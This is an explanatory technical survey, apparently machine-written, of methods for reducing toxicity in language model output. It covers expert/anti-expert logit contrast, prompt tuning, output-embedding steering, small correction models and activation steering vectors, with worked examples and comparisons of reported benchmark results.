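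Liu and colleagues attribute this to a less effective contrast. The base model was trained on all kinds of web pages and the anti-expert only on comments, so the differences between their logits reflect style and subject as well as toxicity. Subtracting the anti-expert's logits therefore also pushes the output away from harmless features of comments.

The formula can also inflate rare tokens. If a token has a probability of 0.01 in the base model and 0.001 in the anti-expert, its weight with α = 2 is 0.01³ / 0.001² = 1. A token with a probability of 0.5 in both models gets 0.5³ / 0.5² = 0.5, so the rare token ends up twice as likely as the common one. DExperts limits this effect by dropping the base model's least likely tokens before applying the formula.

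### Steering a model through its programming interface

DExperts needs only the base model's output, so Liu and colleagues could also steer GPT-3 Ada, which OpenAI offered only as an online service. The service returned the logarithms of the 100 highest next-token probabilities. These logarithms work as well as logits because the two differ by the same constant for every token, and softmax removes that constant.

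Liu and colleagues adjusted those 100 values with their GPT-2 experts and sampled from the result. GPT-3 splits text into the same tokens as GPT-2, so they could match the logits one to one. EMT fell from 0.525 to 0.293 and TP from 0.515 to 0.111, about as much as on GPT-2.

### Building the experts into the base model

Running three models takes time and memory. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a 20-token continuation took 0.09 seconds without steering and between 0.19 and 0.33 seconds with it, depending on the size of the experts. Surana and colleagues measured a much larger slowdown, from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds.

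Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Rewards Alongside Tokens*, found that DExperts with large experts needed 3.05 times the memory and 2.97 times the time of GPT-2 Large alone. They reduced this overhead by widening the base model. They extend each activation h to a longer list [h, h′] and train only the weights that compute h′. Those weights can use h as input, but blocks of zeros stop h′ from influencing h, so the original logits stay the same. The extra numbers at the last layer supply the signals that would otherwise come from the expert and anti-expert.

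This version took 1.03 times as long as the unsteered model and used 1.27 times the memory. Its EMT was 0.295 and its TP 0.119, both slightly better than for DExperts, but its perplexity was 38.6. The component is still large, adding about 470 million parameters. When Yuan and colleagues trained only an output layer on the frozen model, EMT was 0.389 and perplexity 44.8, so computing the signal seems to require more than an output layer.

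### A trained prompt in place of a second model

*Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding* (Niu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced DetoxiGen, a method with a far smaller trained part. It runs the same frozen model twice, once with the ordinary prompt and once with 100 virtual tokens in front of that prompt. These virtual tokens are lists of numbers in the format of token embeddings, but they don't correspond to words. Niu and colleagues adjusted the numbers until the model predicted toxic comments well, a technique called prompt tuning. DetoxiGen uses the model with this prefix as the anti-expert and has no non-toxic expert.

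In GPT-2 Large, each embedding has 1,280 entries, so the component has 128,000 numbers, which is less than 0.02% of the model's size. Niu and colleagues trained it on the same 160,000 or so toxic comments that Liu and colleagues used.

DetoxiGen combines probabilities where DExperts combines logits:

new P = P + α(P − P⁻)

Here P⁻ comes from the run with the toxic prefix. Any result below 0 becomes 0, any above 1 becomes 1, and the program rescales the rest to add up to 1. With α = 5, the value that Niu and colleagues chose, the base and anti-expert probabilities in the earlier table give:

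- **her:** 0.50 + 5(0.50 − 0.60) = 0
- **his:** 0.30 + 5(0.30 − 0.25) = 0.55
- **a:** 0.20 + 5(0.20 − 0.15) = 0.45

Niu and colleagues say that probabilities worked better than logits in early experiments, but give no figures. One likely reason is that using probabilities shifts rare tokens less. The token with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001 would rise only to 0.055, well below the common token's 0.5.

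The paper reports an EMT of 0.254, a TP of 0.115 and a perplexity of 27.5 on GPT-2 Large. The steered text is much more fluent than that of DExperts without an expert, but the two methods differ in both formula and training, so it is unclear which change helped more. The paper presents these figures as results on 10,000 test prompts, but the same figures appear in its tables for 1,000 validation prompts. The unsteered model had an EMT of 0.499 on the validation prompts, so the reduction in EMT would be about 49%, compared with 40% for DExperts.

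A prefix trained for a small model could in principle steer a larger one, with the small model supplying P⁻. This worked less well than giving the larger model its own prefix. GPT-2 XL had an EMT of 0.278 with its own prefix and 0.352 with GPT-2 Small as the anti-expert. The gap was narrower for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which had an EMT of 0.277 with its own prefix and 0.295 with the 7-billion-parameter model. Small experts did not have this problem in DExperts, probably because the expert and anti-expert were the same size and their weaknesses cancelled out. Here DetoxiGen subtracts a small model from a large one, so the difference also reflects how well each model writes.

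DetoxiGen saves memory but does little to reduce computation, because the base model still processes every token twice. Niu and colleagues give no timings.

### One matrix on the output embeddings

LM-Steer, by Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, avoids the second run. It changes the last calculation in the base model, which turns an activation into logits. Every token v has an output embedding eᵥ, a list of numbers as long as the activation h. The token's logit is the dot product hᵀeᵥ, the sum of the products of their matching entries. LM-Steer replaces eᵥ with (I + εW)eᵥ, so the logit becomes

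hᵀeᵥ + ε · hᵀWeᵥ

W is the trained matrix and ε is the steering strength. Han and colleagues trained W to make non-toxic comments more likely under +ε and toxic comments more likely under −ε. They also trained a second matrix, which had the same sign in both cases, to capture the general difference between comments and ordinary web text. This matrix has much the same purpose as the non-toxic expert in DExperts.

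The effect of steering depends on the context, as a toy example shows. Suppose the lists have two entries and the second is related to insults. The embedding of "fool" is (1, 2) and that of "beginner" is (1, 0). If the activation after "Only a" is (1, 1), their logits are 3 and 1. Suppose W sets the first entry to zero and flips the sign of the second. With ε = 0.5, steering changes the embedding of "fool" to (1, 1) and lowers its logit to 2, while the logit of "beginner" stays at 1. In an essay about Shakespeare's jesters, the activation might instead be (3, 0), and both words would have a logit of 3 with or without steering.

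For GPT-2 Large, W has 1,280 × 1,280 entries, or about 1.6 million, equal to 0.2% of the model's size. Han and colleagues report an EMT of 0.249, a TP of 0.089 and a perplexity of 28.3, with generation taking 1.24 times as long as without steering. On the larger GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, EMT fell from 0.364 to 0.265 and perplexity hardly changed.

The size of the effect on GPT-2 Large is uncertain. When Han and colleagues tested different steering strengths to choose one, the same setting gave an EMT of only 0.370 and a TP of 0.198. They do not explain the difference. They also say they scored fluency with GPT-2 Large, whereas Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, so the perplexities are not strictly comparable.

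Han and colleagues also trained a simpler component, a "soft blacklist", which adds a fixed amount to each token's logit whatever the context. Its results were surprisingly close to the matrix's, with an EMT of 0.270, a TP of 0.154 and a perplexity of 18.3. Much of the toxicity that these tests measure must therefore come from particular words. The matrix has a clearer advantage in TP than in EMT, but it does not produce more fluent text as measured by perplexity.

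In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) steer a model without any training. They count how often each token occurs in texts with and without the desired property and convert the counts into a score for each token, giving less weight to rare tokens. At each step, they add 1.5 to the logits of the 50 highest-scoring tokens among the base model's 100 most likely. This multiplies the probability of each relative to any of the other 50 by about 4.5.

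The toxicity test measured how often a judge model identified the intended class of generated text, including text deliberately steered to be toxic. Accuracy was 78.3% for the method and 76.9% for DExperts. The test does not show how much toxicity the method would remove from ordinary output.

### Comparing the results on GPT-2 Large

The timings below come from Yuan and colleagues for DExperts and the widened model, and from Han and colleagues for LM-Steer.

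| Method | Parameters in the component | EMT | TP | Perplexity | Time relative to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | none | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.5 | 1 |
| DExperts, large experts | 1.55 billion | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 | 2.97 |
| Widened base model | 470 million | 0.295 | 0.119 | 38.6 | 1.03 |
| DetoxiGen | 128,000 | 0.254 | 0.115 | 27.5 | not reported |
| LM-Steer | 1.6 million | 0.249 | 0.089 | 28.3 | 1.24 |

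The component can clearly be thousands of times smaller without losing the effect. The ranking of the methods is less certain, because the later papers copied the 2021 figures for the unsteered model and DExperts and compared them with new measurements of their own methods.

Newer measurements of the unsteered model's toxicity are lower. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) gives GPT-2 Large an EMT of 0.385 before steering, but still lists DExperts at 0.314. If Perspective now gives lower scores than it did in 2021, newer methods would look better even if they removed no more toxicity. Different prompts could also explain part of the gap. The same paper lists LTLA, a method that uses a statistical model of how the text may continue, with an EMT of 0.152 and a perplexity of 29.8. An EMT of 0.152 is a large improvement on 0.385, but a smaller one than a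 comparison with 0.527 would suggest.

### Mixing in a calibration model

In *Detoxification of Large Language Models through Output-layer Fusion with a Calibration Model*, Tian, Deng and colleagues (2025) train a compact model on safe text and mix a little of its last activation into that of the base model. They don't use a toxic model for contrast.

The calibration model has three layers and the base models have 32, but the activations in both have 4,096 entries. Tian and colleagues started from the token embeddings of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat so that the small model would not have to learn the language from scratch. They then trained it to predict the text in WildJailbreak, a collection of about 262,000 safety-training examples.

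**Alignment.** Two models can have activations of the same length in which the entries mean different things. Tian and colleagues therefore trained a matrix A to translate from the calibration model to the base model. For a token that both models share, let e be its embedding in the calibration model and e* its embedding in the base model. They also drew ten other shared tokens at random as negative samples, with base-model embeddings n₁ to n₁₀. The training minimises

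−log [ exp(Ae · e*) / (exp(Ae · e*) + Σₖ exp(Ae · nₖ)) ]

The fraction is the probability of picking the right token out of eleven when the choice depends on the dot products. The loss would be ln 11, or about 2.40, if all eleven products were equal, and 0.07 if the right token's product were 5 higher than each of the others. Without the negative samples, A could make the first product large by moving every token in the same direction.

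**Mixing.** Both models process the prompt. If h_C is the last activation of the calibration model and h_B that of the base model, the new activation is

h = 0.1 · Ah_C + 0.9 · h_B

The base model computes its next token from h. If h goes straight into a linear output layer U, which multiplies it by a fixed matrix, then

Uh = 0.1 · UAh_C + 0.9 · Uh_B

The first term contains the logits that the base model's output layer would compute from the translated activation alone, and the second contains the base model's own logits. The method therefore takes a weighted average of the two. With base logits of 2, 1 and 0, calibration logits of 0, 2 and 1, and a weight of 0.1 on the calibration logits, the mixture is 1.8, 1.1 and 0.1. The first token's probability falls from 0.67 to 0.60.

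Such a small weight steers the model only weakly. Suppose the base model gives a toxic and a harmless token equal probability, while the calibration model makes the toxic token 100 times less likely than the harmless one. After mixing, the toxic token is still 100^(−0.1) ≈ 0.63 times as likely as the harmless one. A larger weight would strengthen the effect but also replace more of a 32-layer model's predictions with those of a three-layer model. The method has no anti-expert to subtract, so the small model's weaknesses enter the mixture along with its preference for harmless tokens.

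Tian and colleagues tested four variants of LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters on the 1,199 "challenging" prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Toxicity is on a scale up to 100:

| Base model | Toxicity: original | Without alignment | With alignment | Perplexity: original | Without alignment | With alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncensored chat | 41.59 | 42.48 | 41.07 | 4.62 | 5.24 | 4.65 |
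| GTL-Delta | 39.15 | 40.43 | 38.56 | 5.64 | 6.20 | 6.18 |
| Meditron (medicine) | 46.18 | 47.09 | 46.17 | 5.20 | 5.71 | 5.16 |
| Finance | 41.87 | 41.11 | 38.59 | 7.05 | 7.61 | 7.39 |

Toxicity fell by 0.01 to 3.3 points with alignment. Without it, three of the four models became more toxic, and perplexity rose for all four. The alignment matrix matters even though the calibration model's embeddings came from the same family as the base models.

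The reductions are very small. Differences of about half a point could easily be chance with this number of prompts, so only the finance model provides reasonable evidence that the method works. Tian and colleagues call the reductions moderate and point to improved sample outputs, but a few selected samples cannot make up for nearly unchanged averages. The calibration model is compact, but it learned from hundreds of thousands of examples, so this is not a small-data method either.

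### What these methods require

Combining logits makes sense only if the same position in each list stands for the same token. *Detoxification for LLM* notes that both models share one vocabulary in contrastive decoding, which uses the DExperts formula without an expert. Niu and colleagues suggest that models with different vocabularies could be combined on the tokens they share, but they did not try it.

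Han and colleagues moved a trained matrix W between models. They used 4,000 shared words to learn a map H from the new model's embeddings to the old one's, then replaced W with HᵀWH. The map was imprecise, so they cut the steering strength to a tenth. Even so, the transferred matrix gave GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium an EMT of about 0.31. The alignment matrix of Tian and colleagues might also connect different model families, but all four of their base models came from LLaMA-2.

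The methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. DExperts can work with a list of top probabilities from an online service. LM-Steer needs the output embeddings, the calibration model needs the last activation, and DetoxiGen needs to place trained embeddings in front of the prompt. When even the probabilities are hidden, *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* adjusts the input embeddings and observes how the output changes.

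Every method adds some computation for each token. LM-Steer adds one matrix multiplication, while DExperts runs two more language models. Parameter counts predict the delay poorly. In the test by Liu and colleagues, the two smallest experts doubled GPT-2 Large's generation time, even though together they have a third as many parameters as that model.

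## How does a small correction model repair a large model's output?

A correction model runs after the base model has finished. It reads the prompt and the continuation and writes a new version of the continuation, which may be identical to the original. Because the correction model uses only text, the two models can have different vocabularies, and the base model can be an online service that returns only text.

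### Earlier correction models

Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, trained such a model to reduce toxicity. They sampled several continuations per prompt from GPT-2 Large, scored them with Perspective, and paired toxic ones with less toxic ones for the same prompt. The probability of choosing a pair for training was proportional to

exp(α · fall in toxicity + β · similarity)

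The correction model, another GPT-2 Large, was therefore trained mostly on changes that removed a lot of toxicity and kept the rest of the text. With up to three rounds of correction, EMT fell from 0.527 to 0.171 and TP from 0.520 to 0.026, while perplexity rose only from 11.3 to 11.8. These are large improvements, but the training used 85,000 prompts and a correction model as big as the base model. Perspective supplied both the training signal and the test scores, which favours the method.

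Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, applied the idea to chat models. They collected answers to about 27,000 questions, had GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators revise them, and trained correction models of 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters on up to 50,000 examples. They trained each correction model only once and used it with 11 base models, including GPT-4. They scored harmlessness by comparing corrected answers with the originals and subtracting the percentage of losses from the percentage of wins. On one set of test questions, the 7-billion-parameter version scored +47.0 with Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, but only +2.4 with the safety-trained Llama2-70B-Chat.

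### The training objective

Shang and colleagues adapted Aligner to toxic continuations. To build their correction model, the Detoxifier, they fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters, on their antidote dataset of original and corrected texts.

Let x be a prompt, y a continuation that the base model might write, and c the corrected continuation. The base model produces y with probability π(y | x), and the correction model then produces c with probability μ(c | x, y). Many different first continuations could lead to the same c, so its total probability is a sum over all of them:

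π′(c | x) = Σ_y μ(c | x, y) · π(y | x)

Nobody can compute this sum for real text because there are too many possible continuations. But no term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term. Taking the term for y₀, the first continuation in the training record, gives

π′(c | x) ≥ μ(c | x, y₀) · π(y₀ | x)

and taking negative logarithms reverses the inequality:

−log π′(c | x) ≤ −log μ(c | x, y₀) − log π(y₀ | x)

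The left-hand side is the loss that training should ideally reduce, and the right-hand side is a ceiling on it. The last term depends only on the base model, which does not change, so training can ignore it and minimise

−log μ(c | x, y₀)

This requires the three texts but no access to the base model's weights or probabilities.

Suppose the base model has three possible continuations, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the correction model assigns them probabilities c of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.4. Multiplying each pair and adding the products gives 0.30 + 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.41, so the loss is −ln 0.41 = 0.89. If the training record contains the first continuation, the ceiling on the loss is −ln 0.6 − ln 0.5 = 0.51 + 0.69 = 1.20. Raising c for that continuation from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the ceiling to 0.80.

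With real text, the ceiling can be far above the loss. A 20-token continuation with a perplexity of 30 has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰, which alone adds 68 to the ceiling. The derivation therefore guarantees little about the final output. In practice, the model learns through ordinary supervised training to predict the corrected text from the prompt and the original continuation.

### Copying before correcting

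To keep the Detoxifier from editing good text needlessly, Shang and colleagues split the training into two phases, as Ji and colleagues had done:

1. **Copying.** On 20% of the data, the target is the original prompt and continuation, unchanged.
2. **Correcting.** On the rest, the target is the corrected prompt and continuation.

After the copying phase, the model already gives a high probability to every token that the corrected version shares with the original. The loss in the correcting phase comes mainly from the tokens that differ, so training changes the model most where the text needs to change.

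Shang and colleagues tried several proportions of copying, and 20% gave the best balance between low toxicity and text quality. Ji and colleagues also got better results with some copying than with none. They found a direction in Aligner's activations that controlled how much it edited. Adding this direction made Aligner rewrite more, and subtracting it made Aligner copy the text almost unchanged. The model had evidently learned copying and correcting as two ends of one scale.

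It is less certain that the Detoxifier leaves harmless text alone, because Shang and colleagues do not report how often it changes a harmless continuation. They do report that LLaMA2-7B kept its accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test, but a multiple-choice answer is much easier to copy than a sentence. They also do not mention checking the copying examples for toxicity. If some of them contain toxic text, the model is first trained to reproduce it and then has to unlearn this.

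### One prompt from start to finish

Suppose someone enters "That clown of a waiter brought".

1. The base model continues with "cold soup, because he is a fool".
2. The Detoxifier receives the prompt and the continuation.
3. It rewrites the prompt as "That new waiter brought".
4. It then writes a continuation to fit, such as "cold soup, but he soon replaced it".

If the prompt had been "The waiter brought" and the continuation "two menus and some water", the Detoxifier should have copied both.

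Unusually, the Detoxifier has to learn to correct the prompt as well as the continuation, but the printed loss covers only the corrected continuation. The paper also does not specify whether the perplexity and relevance scores use the original prompt or the rewritten one. A cleaner prompt could improve both scores even if the continuation stayed the same.

### Results on five base models

Shang and colleagues trained the Detoxifier once, on text from GPT-2 XL, and used it with four base models. They tested each on 10,000 random prompts and 5,000 toxic ones from RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations per prompt. Each cell gives the value before and after correction:

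| Base model | Prompts | EMT | TP | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | random | 0.563 → 0.235 | 0.584 → 0.071 | 32.6 → 26.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B | random | 0.571 → 0.223 | 0.594 → 0.059 | 33.8 → 25.3 |
| OPT-6.7B | random | 0.644 → 0.239 | 0.688 → 0.069 | 31.2 → 23.1 |
| Mistral-7B | random | 0.589 → 0.226 | 0.621 → 0.064 | 43.8 → 25.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | toxic | 0.806 → 0.354 | 0.921 → 0.243 | 67.9 → 50.0 |
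| LLaMA2-7B | toxic | 0.854 → 0.362 | 0.961 → 0.262 | 42.2 → 24.1 |
| OPT-6.7B | toxic | 0.893 → 0.405 | 0.981 → 0.251 | 40.4 → 23.3 |
| Mistral-7B | toxic | 0.871 → 0.383 | 0.972 → 0.254 | 50.7 → 21.5 |

The reductions are large for every model, though about a quarter of the toxic prompts still led to at least one toxic continuation. DESTEIN, the steering-vector method of Li and colleagues, was the strongest competitor on toxicity. For GPT-2 XL on random prompts, it reached an EMT of 0.269 and a TP of 0.127. However, its perplexity was 43.3, and its relevance was 0.429, compared with the Detoxifier's 0.531.

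Shang and colleagues also tested davinci-002, an OpenAI model whose weights are not public. Its EMT fell from 0.453 to 0.172 on random prompts and from 0.681 to 0.375 on toxic ones. This is good evidence that the method works without access to the base model's weights, although they report no TP or perplexity for this test.

### Whose writing is the final text?

Low toxicity and low perplexity would be less impressive if the Detoxifier replaced the base model's text with its own. The training data may encourage this. Aligner's annotators revised existing answers, but the base model wrote the antidote dataset's corrected continuations as new text from the edited prompt. If these have little in common with the original continuations, the Detoxifier can learn to ignore the originals.

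LLaMA2-7B, which scored all of these texts, assigned a perplexity of 33.8 to its own continuations and 25.3 to the Detoxifier's rewrites of them. The Detoxifier has a seventh as many parameters and is unlikely to write better prose, so its rewrites are probably just more predictable. Part of the drop also comes from its sampling rule, CW-cutoff, which excludes unlikely tokens. When Shang and colleagues gave the Detoxifier the same top-p sampling as the base models, the perplexity of its rewrites of GPT-2 XL's text was 29.1, and their relevance fell to 0.492, slightly below the unsteered model's 0.506. They report no human ratings that would show whether the rewrites read better.

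The corrected outputs of different base models are also very similar in toxicity. On random prompts, EMT ranged from 0.563 to 0.644 before correction and from 0.223 to 0.239 after. Welleck and colleagues saw a similar convergence when they reused their correction model on larger base models. Toxicity fell from 0.383 to 0.027 for GPT-2 XL, from 0.182 to 0.025 for GPT-3, and from 0.275 to 0.023 for a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

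However, the base model still influences the corrected text. On toxic prompts, the four models in the table rank in the same order for EMT before and after correction, and GPT-2 XL's corrected text has about twice the perplexity of the others'. If the Detoxifier didn't use the first continuation, the choice of base model should make no difference.

The obvious test is to let the Detoxifier write from the prompt alone and compare the results, but Shang and colleagues do not report one. *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar comparison for Aligner on other tasks. The scores below are the percentage of answers that GPT-4 preferred to a reference answer, adjusted for length:

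| Models | Task | Large model alone | Small model alone | Large model, then small Aligner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B and 1B | following instructions | 7.7 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Llama, 8B and 1B | summarising | 65.7 | 39.3 | 47.7 |
| Qwen, 14B and 3B | following instructions | 12.5 | 11.7 | 12.8 |
| Qwen, 14B and 3B | summarising | 59.8 | 57.0 | 58.2 |

A 1-billion-parameter Aligner lowered the quality of the 8-billion-parameter model's output most of the way to the small model's level. The 3-billion-parameter Aligner reduced quality only slightly, but the small Qwen model was already almost as good as the large one. In a separate test of harmlessness, the small Llama Aligner lowered the large model's score from 65.3 to 48.9 with GPT-4 as judge, and from 66.6 to 64.8 with a Qwen model as judge.

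Aligner was the rival method in that paper, so it may not have been tuned carefully. Finishing a sentence in 20 tokens is also easier than summarising a long post, so a small model may do it well enough. Still, the comparison shows that a correction model can remove a large model's strengths along with its faults, and toxicity scores and perplexity would not reveal that loss.

### The wait for a first answer

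Shang and colleagues timed five methods on 25 prompts. The Detoxifier took 3.09 seconds, Self-Detoxify 3.15, GeDi 3.32, DExperts 5.31 and DATG-P 5.78. The Detoxifier, their own method, was only 2% faster than Self-Detoxify, though they describe it as much faster than all the others. They give no time for the base model alone, so we don't know how much time the Detoxifier adds. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that Aligner adds computation to every answer because a second model has to run.

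Correction also adds a delay that is easy to miss with short continuations but matters in a chat. A base model can normally show its first word at once, whereas a correction model has to wait for the base model's complete answer. If the base model writes 50 tokens per second, the wait is 0.4 seconds for a 20-token continuation and 10 seconds for a 500-token answer.

*Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shortened the wait for the first token by correcting one sentence at a time. The larger base model writes a sentence, the correction model rewrites it, and the base model continues from the rewritten version. Aligner took ten times as long as Stream Aligner to produce its first token. Correcting each sentence in turn also makes more use of the base model, because each new sentence it writes builds on corrected text.

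The effect on safety was erratic. With a 2-billion-parameter correction model and Llama2-70B-Chat, the harmlessness score, calculated as for Aligner, ranged from −32.7 to +36.0 depending on how many sentences the smaller model corrected. The abstract reports only the highest score. Lou and colleagues attribute the variation to unstable evaluation, but that instability also makes the highest score hard to trust.

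### How much data the Detoxifier needs

Shang and colleagues describe their training dataset as small but do not give its size, and none of their experiments varies the amount of training data. The prompts come from the training part of RealToxicityPrompts, so there could be a few hundred records or tens of thousands. The paper appeared in March 2026, and its official page lists no code or supplement that would give the number.

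Related work suggests that correction models need a lot of data. Ji and colleagues trained theirs on 20,000 to 50,000 examples, and Welleck and colleagues used even more prompts. Yu, Zhao and colleagues argue in *Text Detoxification* that existing methods of rewriting toxic social media posts depend on expensive hand-made pairs and use data inefficiently. The Detoxifier may need less data because its continuations are short and it starts from a capable pretrained model, but nobody has shown that a few hundred records are enough.

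## How is a steering vector learned from a few dozen sentences?

A program adds a steering vector to the base model's activations at one or more layers while the model processes a text, and the later layers compute the logits from the changed activations. The base model's weights stay the same, and no second model runs. A few dozen example sentences can be enough to compute the vector.

### Toxicity as a direction

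Adding the same vector everywhere can work only if toxic and non-toxic texts differ in roughly the same way each time. Some concepts behave like this. The vector from "king" to "queen", for example, points in much the same direction as the vectors from other male words to their female counterparts. Li and colleagues, who developed DeStein, reasoned that a similar vector might lead from toxic to non-toxic text.

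The researchers used probes to test whether toxicity is a direction in the model's activations. A probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. It can separate toxic from non-toxic texts only if a flat boundary divides their activations. In GPT-2 Large, a probe separated the two kinds of text well at one point in the 23rd layer but did little better than guessing at another point in the 12th, so toxicity is a direction in only some parts of the model.

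The direction may also represent swearing better than other kinds of toxicity. Cho, Kim and Ko (2025), in *DAPI*, trained a probe on GPT-2 Large's last layer and looked up the tokens whose embeddings were most similar to the probe's weights. The six they list are all obscenities. The probe classified 91% of unseen comments correctly, but about 90% of the comments in the dataset were non-toxic, so labelling every comment non-toxic would have been almost as accurate on the same mix.

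### Averages and classifiers

Suppose that an activation has only two numbers. Two toxic texts have activations of (2, 1) and (4, 3), and two non-toxic texts have (1, 2) and (1, 4). The averages are (3, 2) for the toxic texts and (1, 3) for the non-toxic ones, and the steering vector is the difference:

v = (1, 3) − (3, 2) = (−2, 1)

To steer an activation h with strength α, the program replaces it with h + αv. At a strength of 0.5 it adds (−1, 0.5), so (4, 3) becomes (3, 3.5). At a strength of 1, the two toxic activations become (0, 2) and (2, 4). Their average is now (1, 3), the same as for the non-toxic texts, but their first numbers are 0 and 2, while the first number is 1 for both non-toxic texts.

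As Rodríguez and colleagues explain, an early method called ActAdd uses the difference between two contrasting prompts. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) averages the difference over a dataset of such pairs.

Inference-time intervention (ITI) instead trains a classifier, called a probe, and moves activations at right angles to the probe's boundary. In the toy example, the first number is larger in both toxic texts and the second is larger in both non-toxic ones, so the line where the two numbers are equal separates them. The direction at right angles to this line is (−1, 1), not (−2, 1). A probe gives weight to the differences that help tell the two sets apart, rather than including every difference as an average does.

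### DeStein's vectors for attention heads

Each layer of a typical language model has two parts. In the attention part, several heads work side by side, and each collects information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately. The layer adds both outputs to the activation it received:

new activation = old activation + attention output + feed-forward output

Li and colleagues compute a separate mean-difference vector z for every head in every layer. For GPT-2 Large they used 20 of their self-generated pairs. They also train a probe for each head and use its accuracy on held-out texts as a weight:

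steered head output = h + α · accuracy · z

With the paper's α of 0.38, a head whose probe is 95% accurate gets 0.36 of its vector. A head whose probe is 50% accurate, no better than chance, still gets 0.19. The weights therefore do little to limit steering in heads that carry no information about toxicity, which may be why they barely affected the results. In a test on 100 prompts, EMT was 0.203 with the weights and 0.207 without them, and TP was the same.

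The method as a whole worked well. In the main tests, half of the prompts were toxic:

| Base model | EMT | TP | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.557 → 0.203 | 0.567 → 0.061 | 27.3 → 37.8 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.539 → 0.296 | 0.550 → 0.170 | 17.7 → 29.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 0.543 → 0.353 | 0.560 → 0.190 | 17.0 → 20.3 |

DExperts reached an EMT of 0.270 on the GPT-2 Large prompts, but its perplexity was 74.4. It also made generation 246% slower, while DeStein made it 14% slower. GPT-4 rated DeStein's text above DExperts' in 79% of comparisons, and Google's Gemini did so in 63%.

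The larger models, for which Li and colleagues used 40 pairs, were harder to steer. LLaMA2-7B became much less fluent by this measure, and LLaMA2-13B's score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 55.7% to 53.0%. The weakest result was for OPT-6.7B, whose TP fell only from 0.661 to 0.382 while its perplexity doubled.

Applying the vectors to the feed-forward parts instead of the attention heads failed badly. On the 100 test prompts, perplexity rose to 148 and EMT was 0.404, twice as high as with the attention heads. Steering both parts together gave an EMT of 0.249 and a perplexity of 60. Oddly, this text was more fluent than when only the feed-forward parts were steered, so the steering strength may have suited some of these settings better than others. The result is a good reason not to add DeStein's vectors to the feed-forward parts, but other methods can work there, as LinEAS steers feed-forward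 output in Gemma2-2B with little damage.

### LinEAS: a scale and a shift for every number

LinEAS (linear end-to-end activation steering) replaces the fixed vector with a small adjustment to each number in an activation. Its developers at Apple presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Maiorca, a co-author, describes the latest version of the method and its results in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026).

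The 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic training sentences come from Jigsaw's comments and are not paired. Each number z in a steered activation becomes

ωz + b

where ω is a learned scale and b a learned shift. With ω = 1 and b = 0 nothing changes. Keeping every ω at 1 and learning only the shifts would give an ordinary steering vector. For Qwen2.5-7B, the 64 sentences determine about 200,000 scales and shifts.

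The training loss measures how different the toxic and non-toxic activations still are. For one number in one layer, the calculation has four steps:

1. Record the number's value for every toxic and every non-toxic sentence.
2. Sort the toxic values and the non-toxic values separately.
3. Match the smallest toxic value with the smallest non-toxic value, the next smallest with the next smallest, and so on.
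4. Square the differences and average them.

The result is the squared one-dimensional Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values in one set have to move to match the other set. The total loss is the sum of these distances over every number in every steered layer.

Suppose three toxic sentences give the values 1, 3 and 5, and three non-toxic sentences give 0, 1 and 2:

| Adjustment | Toxic values afterwards | Differences from 0, 1, 2 | Loss |
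|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 14/3 ≈ 4.67 |
| Shift of −2 | −1, 1, 3 | −1, 0, 1 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |
| Scale of 0.5, shift of −0.5 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The best shift is −2, the difference between the averages. It still leaves an error because the toxic values are twice as spread out, which only scaling can correct. To steer more gently, a program can move each number only part of the way. At half strength, 5 would move to 3.5, halfway to its target of 2.

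With sorting, the sentences don't have to be paired in advance. A toxic sentence can also be matched with a different sentence for each number.

However, the loss ignores how the numbers in an activation vary together. Suppose the toxic activations are (0, 1) and (1, 0) and the non-toxic ones are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each number takes the values 0 and 1 in both sets, so the loss is zero even though no toxic activation matches a non-toxic one. Maiorca explains that 32 sentences are too few to estimate how thousands of numbers vary together, and reports that the simple loss worked better than one that compares whole activations. The loss also doesn't use any text that the steered model writes. Training makes the activations similar in the hope that the output will be less toxic.

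### Why the layers train together

Corrections that work separately can overshoot when a model uses them together. Suppose two layers each compute one number, and the second layer doubles what it receives. A toxic sentence gives 4 and then 8, and a non-toxic sentence gives 2 and then 4. Fitting each layer separately on the unmodified model gives corrections of −2 and −4. When both are active, the first correction lowers 4 to 2, and the second layer doubles that to 4, which already matches the non-toxic sentence. The second correction then lowers it to 0.

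Lin-AcT deals with part of this problem. It is the linear version of Activation Transport, which Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*. It also learns a scale and a shift for each number. Lin-AcT can fit the layers in order and recompute the activations after each one, so in the example it would find that the second layer needs no correction. However, it cannot revise an earlier correction that causes trouble later.

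LinEAS adjusts all layers at once. At each of 1,000 training steps, toxic sentences pass through the model with the current corrections in place. The gradient for each scale and shift accounts for its effect on the loss at its own layer and at every later one. The non-toxic sentences pass through the unmodified model, so their activations need to be computed only once.

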